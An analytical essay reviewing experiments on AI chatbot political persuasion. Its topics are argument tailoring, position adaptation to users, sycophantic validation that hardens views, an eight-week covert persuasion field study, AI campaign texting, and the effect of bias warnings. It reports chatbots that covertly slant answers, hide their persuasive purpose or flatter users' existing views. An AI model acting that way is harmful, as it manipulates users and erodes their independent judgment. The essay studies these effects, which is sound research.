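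A small gain from tailoring makes sense if people respond to arguments in similar ways. Suppose a builder moves 5 points towards higher immigration after hearing about wage studies and 4 after hearing about staff shortages in care homes, while a care-home manager moves 4 points after the first argument and 5 after the second. Giving both people the same argument produces an average shift of 4.5 points, and giving each the better one produces 5, only half a point more. If the builder moved 8 and 1 instead, and the manager 1 and 8, tailoring would raise the average from 4.5 to 8. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that their results fit theories in which people's responses differ only a little. A chatbot that makes 20 or 30 claims in one conversation can also include both arguments without knowing whom it is talking to.

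*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, a working paper by the economist Johannes Walter (2025), suggests that people may notice tailoring without being more persuaded by it. Walter tried to move Americans with clear views on immigration towards the middle of a seven-point scale. He assigned them to talk to a chatbot, talk to a person paid a bonus for success, or read a list of arguments. People enjoyed the chatbot more than the other two and felt that it better addressed their individual concerns. All three treatments reduced their distance from the middle by about 10 percentage points, with no significant differences between treatments.

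Those 10 points probably overstate the effect. Walter excluded people who started exactly in the middle, and some of those who remained would have given a more moderate answer the second time just because survey answers vary. The experiment had no untreated group to measure that shift. With only 838 people, it may also have been too small to detect a small benefit from tailoring.

### When the conclusion already suits the user

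A study of views on defence spending appears to show a much larger effect of matching the message to the person. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 Americans to rate, on an eight-point scale, whether the US should spend more or less on defence. Each person then talked to a chatbot that argued for less spending, argued for more or stayed neutral. The researchers write that people tended to follow a chatbot aligned with their values and to resist a misaligned one, sometimes moving further the other way.

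"Aligned" here describes the chatbot's conclusion. With the chatbot that argued for lower defence spending, liberals counted as aligned and conservatives as misaligned. Neither chatbot chose its side to suit the user, and under the published instructions both were to draw on fiscal conservatism with everyone. The study therefore provides little evidence about tailored arguments. It does provide some evidence about what happens when a chatbot's conclusion is close to the user's politics, as it would be if the chatbot adapted its position to the user.

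| Participants | Chatbot's side | Lowered preferred spending | Raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Less spending | 23% | 34% |
| Conservatives | Neutral | 17% | 26% |
| Conservatives | More spending | 12% | 48% |
| Liberals | Less spending | 35% | 11% |
| Liberals | Neutral | 13% | 13% |
| Liberals | More spending | 11% | 37% |

Among conservatives, the results fit the researchers' account. The chatbot arguing for more spending had a clear effect, and the one arguing for less had almost none. But liberals followed the misaligned chatbot as often as the aligned one. Wise and colleagues say over half of the liberals resisted the pro-spending chatbot and reinforced their positions, but in the table, 52% of them didn't change their answer and only 11% moved away from the chatbot, slightly fewer than with the neutral chatbot.

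The evidence that a misaligned chatbot backfires is also weak. Twelve of 35 conservatives raised their preferred spending after hearing the case for cuts, compared with nine of 35 after the neutral conversation. Across all participants, the effect of the chatbot arguing for cuts did not differ significantly from that of the neutral one. The researchers excluded 178 of the 514 people they recruited, some because they didn't finish the conversation. If people were more likely to leave a chatbot they disliked, the remaining groups would not be fully comparable.

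In larger studies, people did not generally dismiss a chatbot that argued for the other side. Across all conditions in the *Science* study, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position moved by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. In the comparison with experts, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. These results suggest that a chatbot doesn't have to share someone's politics to influence them. They don't prove that disagreement itself is persuasive, because opponents have more room to move.

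### What agreement does to a user's view

A chatbot that fully adapted its position to each user's would not push users towards a different view, but it might still make them more certain or more extreme.

The most direct evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* by Rathje and colleagues (2025), who ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People also preferred the agreeable chatbots and saw them as unbiased. The researchers concluded that these chatbots made views more extreme mainly by presenting one-sided facts, and that people enjoyed using them mainly because they offered validation.

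If that is right, a chatbot could harden someone's opinion by leaving out what the other side would mention, even without flattering them. The 13-model study found that models do this more often when they know a user's politics. But Rathje and colleagues told their chatbots to agree with users, and an ordinary chatbot that adapts only partly may have a weaker effect.

Walter's first experiment also included an agreeable chatbot, as the control. The 811 participants were Americans who wanted the US either to increase or to reduce its support for Ukraine. One group talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to favor keeping support at its current level, using different arguments for each side. The other group talked to the control chatbot, which the paper calls neutral but which was instructed to make participants feel validated and more confident in their existing position.

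Walter reports that the persuading chatbot reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points relative to the control, and that the effect persisted a month later. Because the control chatbot validated users' views, some of this gap may come from the control group's views hardening. Suppose both groups start two steps from the middle of the scale, and the persuaded group ends 1.6 steps away and the validated group 2.2. Persuasion then accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6-step gap, and hardening for the other 0.2. If the validated group had stayed at 2.0, the gap would be 0.4 steps, all of it from persuasion.

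Comparing the validated group's answers before and after would not show whether validation made people more extreme. Walter excluded people who started in the middle, as in the immigration experiment, so ordinary variation in answers would make the group look more moderate the second time and could hide some hardening. Researchers would need a third group that talked about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, the topic used in the Massachusetts experiment. Without one, the Ukraine result is evidence that validation and persuasion lead to different outcomes, but not that validation makes people more extreme.

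Agreement may also affect whether people act on their views. In the American election experiment, each side's chatbot encouraged its own candidate's supporters to vote and gave the other candidate's supporters reasons not to. Supporters who talked to their own side's chatbot were about 2 points more likely to vote than those who talked to the opposing one. Most of this difference came from encouragement, since the attempts to discourage voting had no detectable effect. Because the chatbots had instructions to promote turnout, the result doesn't show that agreement alone has this effect. In Canada, the equivalent effect was not statistically significant.

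### The kind of adaptation premise 4 needs

In the earlier arithmetic, framing adaptation affects only *p*, the fraction of the gap between user and chatbot that one conversation closes. The experiments suggest it leaves *p* roughly the same or raises it slightly. A 5% gain like the one in the *Science* study would raise *p* from 0.1 to 0.105. No experiment here found that tailoring the arguments for a fixed conclusion made them clearly less persuasive overall, so premise 4 is false for framing adaptation.

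Premise 4 holds only if the chatbot fully adapts its position to the user's, because some of the pull remains whenever *a*, the degree of adaptation, is below 1. The experiments with short biographies found only partial adaptation. Full adaptation is more plausible when a user keeps arguing, since many models ended up agreeing with simulated users on both sides.

Partial position adaptation could help a persuader if people listen more to someone whose view is close to their own. In the first section's example, raising *a* from 0 to 0.5 cut a campaign's effect from 1 point per user to half a point. But if the more moderate conclusion also doubled *p* to 0.2, the effect would return to 1 point.

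Such an increase in *p* seems unlikely, because opponents moved a long way towards conclusions that were far from their own. To test this properly, researchers could randomly assign each user a chatbot that argues for the full position, for the user's own view, or for a point halfway between the two. All three chatbots would need to supply similar amounts of information, since one that argues for a smaller change might also present less evidence. No such experiment seems to have been published.

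A chatbot that agrees completely with a user may still change the user's view, as premise 4 states. If agreement hardens each view by 2 points, a user at +40 on the immigration scale ends at +42 and a user at −40 ends at −42. Their average stays at zero, so a campaign that wants to make the public more restrictive or more open gains nothing. But a campaign that wants a more divided public, or more committed supporters, could gain from a chatbot that agrees with everyone.

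## How much influence survives in everyday use

In the experiments on directed persuasion, researchers paid people to discuss a political subject with a chatbot, which typically argued its case for several minutes. In everyday use, people choose whether to discuss politics with a chatbot, and some never do. An argument that shifts opinion by 10 points in a paid conversation will shift public opinion much less if only a few users encounter it.

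### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured this gap directly. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions in a preregistered field experiment:

- a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally;
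- an unmodified chatbot;
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. Kalla converts these to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers.

The covert chatbot therefore had about a tenth of the effect. Either the policy seldom came up, or the covert arguments were weak when it did, and the averages alone don't show which. The table shows some combinations that would produce an average shift of 0.034.

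| Share of users who met the covert arguments | Average shift among those users (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.03 |

In the first row, covert arguments work almost as well as an open conversation, but few people see them. In that case, a slant on a subject that users ask about every week could have a large effect. In the last row, everyone sees the arguments but hardly anyone changes their views, so slanting a more popular subject would make little difference.

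Transcripts could help separate the two. Which chatbot people have shouldn't affect whether they bring up the policy first, so researchers could look only at people who did and compare those with the covert chatbot to those with the unmodified one.

Political influence in everyday use is probably somewhat weak as well as somewhat rare. A chatbot that has to hide its purpose can only slip a point or two into the answer the user wanted, while one that argues openly can supply dozens of facts. In the large British study, the conditions with more factual claims tended to produce bigger shifts in participants' views.

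Some of the covert effect may also have faded before the eight weeks ended. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of a conversation's effect remained a month later. If the covert conversations were spread evenly over the eight weeks and their effects faded at that rate, about half of the combined effect would have remained at the end. Fading could therefore explain a twofold gap between the covert and open conditions, but not a tenfold one.

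The estimate of 0.034 is also imprecise. If the three groups were equal in size and people's earlier answers explained half the variation in their later ones, chance could move it by about 0.06 in either direction. By that rough calculation, the true covert effect might be zero or nearly three times the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be near 0.36.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right for the average user of an ordinary chatbot. In his experiment, the persuader fully controlled the covert chatbot, whereas an outsider who publishes articles for chatbots to find has far less control. However, a developer could instruct a chatbot to bring up a policy unprompted, though users might notice. The experiment also provides little evidence about position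 adaptation, because its chatbot was designed to take the side opposite to each user's.

### Adding exposure to the arithmetic

The formula in the first section gives the effect of a campaign on someone who hears the chatbot's position. To get the effect on the average user, it needs an exposure rate, e, which is the share of users who hear the chatbot's position on the subject during the period in question. If outsiders shift the chatbot's baseline lean by Δ points, the average user moves by

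e · p · (1 − a) · Δ

where p is still the fraction of the gap that one conversation closes and a is the degree of position adaptation.

With invented values of e = 0.05, p = 0.1, a = 0.5 and Δ = 10, the average user moves 0.025 points on the scale from −100 to +100. Out of every 1,000 users, 50 ask about immigration and move half a point each, and the other 950 don't move.

Estimates of real exposure vary widely. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the question. The share who ask about any one policy must be lower. But 65% of Americans say they at least sometimes see AI-generated summaries in search results, which they can see without consulting a chatbot. If exposure (e) were 0.4 instead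 of 0.05, the same campaign would move the average user eight times as far, by 0.2 points.

A planted web page can only influence users if the chatbot also retrieves it. If 5% of users ask about immigration and the page appears in a tenth of the answers, only 0.5% of users are exposed to it (e = 0.005).

The formula treats exposure and persuadability as unrelated, which may be wrong. People who ask a chatbot about immigration might be undecided and easier to persuade than average. If p were 0.2 for them, the effect on the average user would double to 0.05 points. But if they were committed partisans looking for arguments to use on other people, the effect would shrink.

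### Adaptation in people's own accounts

Most tests of adaptation give a model an invented user. The Princeton researchers instead recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine in the last days before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Each participant asked ChatGPT the same questions from their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and how to vote. Repeating the questions showed how much the answers varied by chance. Two judging models, which were not told whether memory had been on, then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

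With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party, or a little under 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. If matching a user completely meant moving 2 points (another invented value), *a* would be about 0.04. The experiments with short biographies implied values between 0.15 and 0.74.

Those biographies stated the user's ideology outright, but ChatGPT's memory of a real person may contain recipes, work emails and only a few hints about politics. OpenAI may also take more care over questions about candidates just before an election. ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to the voting-advice questions. The answers seem to differ mainly in what they emphasised, while sources and tone hardly changed, so much of the difference was framing adaptation.

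The analysis, which CITP Blog describes as preliminary, covers one product. Participants also asked prepared questions and didn't argue with the answers, and many models change their answers most when users argue. Still, the analysis is the closest measurement so far to what an ordinary user with an ordinary history gets. With a = 0.04 in the invented example, adaptation removes 4% of the campaign's effect on the users who ask, and the average user moves 0.048 points instead of 0.025. But 95% of users never ask, so lack of exposure looks like a much bigger problem than adaptation for a campaign that wants to reach the public through ChatGPT.

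### Campaigns that start the conversation

A campaign can try to raise exposure by contacting voters itself. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how this worked before the 2026 midterms. A campaign gives a vendor its speeches, press releases and website, and the vendor loads them into a chatbot that texts each voter. If a voter replies, the chatbot asks about their concerns and, if the campaign wants, tries to persuade them.

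Most people who receive these messages don't reply. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million messages and had over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2%. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and had about 400 conversations, or 1.7%. These figures come from the firm and the campaign, which have an interest in reporting success.

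In the experiments on national elections, about one in 25 American respondents changed how they said they would vote. If the people who texted back were equally persuadable, Vector's 35,000 conversations would have changed about 1,400 voting intentions, or one for every 2,100 messages, and Parsi's would have changed 16. The true numbers could easily be lower, because people who answer a campaign's text may already support the candidate or may just want to complain. But Santalucia says that 10–20% of those who reply keep the conversation going for at least an hour, far longer than in the experiments, although an hour of texting may contain only a few messages.

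A campaign might find these text conversations worthwhile even if they persuaded almost no one, because they also provide information about voters. Campaigns receive transcripts, and a vendor called Convos.ai scores each voter's support for the candidate from 0 to 100. Parsi used his campaign's results to call people who strongly disagreed with him.

Cost estimates also suggest that the hard part is getting people's attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. A chatbot can write an argument for almost nothing, so if using one cuts the total by only a quarter to a half, most of the money must go towards finding people who will listen.

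### Whether small effects add up

In the forum post *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that impressive laboratory results have not turned into influence on real politics. He reasons that if AI systems can now persuade better than the best humans, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use them, the effects should be visible by now, but he finds no evidence of them.

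Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, reaches a similar view by listing the obstacles to influence. He says that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention. In an earlier article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he says that people are sceptical of political messages in general, that deeply held political views are hard to change, and that participants in the experiments were paid to interact with the models.

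The 2026 midterms offer some support. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, the analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that an operation must first reach people and that most small ones probably fail to. But these were social media accounts, not chatbots. CNA also reports that sponsors, mostly Republican, spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in an election that Democrats won easily. This does not show that the advertisements failed, because no one knows what the result would have been without them.

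Tadepalli's argument has the same limitation. A shift of one percentage point is smaller than the usual error in an opinion poll, so an observer without a control group would never see it. The absence of visible effects is good evidence only against very large effects. Kalla's field experiment, published eight days after Tadepalli's post, is better evidence because it had a control group.

People who worry more about everyday influence, such as Daniel Karell of the history-summary study, reply that small effects can accumulate. This could happen in three ways, and the evidence differs for each.

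A shift of one percentage point among 10 million users amounts to 100,000 people. Political scientists put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one point, and campaigns still spend heavily on it. However, Kalla's chatbot pushed people on both sides away from their own views, so its effects on the overall balance of opinion would partly cancel. A chatbot that pushed everyone in the same direction might produce a similar-sized shift without this cancellation, though Kalla's result concerns an economic policy, and votes may be harder to move.

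Over time, fading limits how much can build up. Suppose that each month's conversations move a user by x points and 40% of whatever has built up survives into the next month. The total approaches

x + 0.4x + 0.16x + … = x / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67x

so years of steady exposure would move the user less than twice as far as a single month. After two months the total is already 1.4x, which is 84% of the maximum. On that assumption, an eight-week experiment would capture most of what longer exposure could do. But fading may slow down after the first month. At 40% a month, the AI's 12.9-point effect in the comparison with expert persuaders would have shrunk to about 0.1 points after five months, yet 1.9 points remained five to ten months later. If part of each month's effect lasts that long, the total could grow well past 1.67x, and an eight-week experiment would miss some of it. The total could also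 grow if people acted on their new opinion, for example by joining a group that reinforced it.

Accumulation across topics is harder to rule out. A chatbot with a consistent lean might move the same user slightly on immigration, taxes, policing and dozens of other issues, and together these shifts might change which party the user prefers. Kalla tested one policy, so his result doesn't show whether this happens. A researcher could repeat his experiment with a chatbot that leans the same way on every political question and measure party preference at the end.

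Exposure may also grow. The Princeton researchers describe chatbots as an increasingly important source of political information. If the share of people who ask them about a policy rose from 5% to 20%, the average effect of a given lean would quadruple, even if chatbots became no more persuasive.

### Messages about a chatbot's bias

Outside the laboratory, politicians also tell voters that chatbots are biased against them, and Donald Trump has issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how such accusations affect chatbots' ability to persuade.

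They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that immigration is a zero-sum competition with native workers for jobs. GPT-4.1 then spent three rounds trying to bring each person round to the consensus among academic economists. Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens:

- a blank one;
- a message that models have biases, with no political direction, which AI companies try to correct;
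- a message that ChatGPT's training data favours sources from the other party;
- a stronger version of that message, with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside a politician from the other party.

Democrats saw Altman with Trump, and Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 after the blank screen, 0.93 after the lighter partisan message and 0.86 after the stronger one. Compared with the blank screen, the stronger message reduced persuasion by 28%, with an uncertainty interval of 16% to 40%. It also cut the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34.4% to 22.1%. Its effect did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats.

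The 28% may be an underestimate. Everyone in the experiment started out agreeing with a misconception, and some would have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation. If this accounts for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, the conversation itself caused a 1.0-point change, and the message removed 34% of it.

A warning can work without mentioning parties. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a short paragraph to read before they talked to a chatbot that argued against their view. The paragraph explained that someone can instruct a model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may then present only one side. In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 topics with Grok 4.5, and some of them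 also learned which side the chatbot would take.

Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut attitude change by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 59%. That figure averages the percentage reductions for each topic and type of appeal. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, the warnings cut attitude change by 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change among people who saw no warning. The two averages weight topics differently, and the 8.4 figure is very uncertain. The warnings clearly helped, but "about half" may overstate their effect. Revealing the chatbot's side had no detectable additional effect. People's trust in AI in general did not fall significantly.

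*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found, in a July experiment on a British online panel, that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive.

### Why some warnings fail

In the writing-assistant study, telling people about the slant did not reduce its effect. Other experiments give mixed results.

| Experiment | What people learned | What the AI did | Effect of the warning or label |
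|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT favours the other party's sources | Argued with them in a chat | 23–28% less persuasion |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can be told to persuade or manipulate | Argued with them in a chat | Roughly a quarter to a half less |
| *Just the Facts* (2026) | The AI would try to persuade them | Argued against a conspiracy belief in a chat | None detected |
| Policy messages | An AI wrote the message | Supplied one written message | None detected |
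| Writing assistant | The assistant was slanted | Suggested words as they wrote | None detected |

The policy-message result is the easiest to explain. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes a study in which researchers showed 1,601 Americans arguments written by AI, telling some that an AI had written them and others that a human expert had. Support for the policies rose by almost 10 percentage points regardless of the label. Knowing that an AI wrote something gives readers no particular reason to think it one-sided, whereas the messages that worked pointed to a motive people could be suspicious of.

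That doesn't explain the writing assistant, because its users did hear about the slant. One difference is that people can answer back in a chat. DiGiuseppe and Robison compared transcripts and found that people who had seen the stronger message wrote more and argued more, rather than simply dismissing what the chatbot told them. Someone writing an essay has no one to argue with, and the assistant's suggestion arrives before they have finished forming their own sentence.

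The slant was also easier to recognise in the chats. A chatbot that has just contradicted someone's view on housing looks like the manipulative AI in the warning. Most users of the writing assistant thought its suggestions were reasonable and balanced, so someone watching for bias might have seen none. If this explains the difference, warnings will help least against a latent slant in ordinary answers, which is also hard to see.

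Both explanations are guesses, because the experiments used different topics, models and wording. Researchers could test them by giving the same warning to people who discuss the death penalty with a chatbot and to people who write about it with a slanted assistant.

Neither explanation fits *Just the Facts* (2026), in which people knew that the AI would try to persuade them, could argue back, and still moved by 9.1 points. However, the estimate of the disclosure's effect is imprecise. Without the disclosure, they would have moved by about 11 points, and the interval for the difference includes a loss of up to 6.1 points, more than half of the effect, so the result may be compatible with the other chat experiments. Orchinik and Rand also suggest that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on political attitudes. Someone who doubts a chatbot's motives can discount its opinion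 of zoning reform but still has reason to consider its evidence that a conspiracy didn't happen.

Even warnings that work leave much of the influence in place. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people used a chatbot to shop for an e-book. Some were told that the chatbot would promote certain titles, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them. They still chose sponsored books substantially more often than people whose chatbot or search page displayed those books without promoting them. But most people care less about which book they choose than about their political opinions, so the shoppers may have had little reason to resist.

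A warning lowers p in the formula whether what the chatbot says is accurate or misleading. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, GPT-4.1 was told to stay truthful, and the partisan messages helped people keep beliefs that most economists reject. The messages also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. A politician who dislikes what chatbots say about immigration may therefore find it easier to convince supporters that the chatbots are biased than to change the chatbots' answers.
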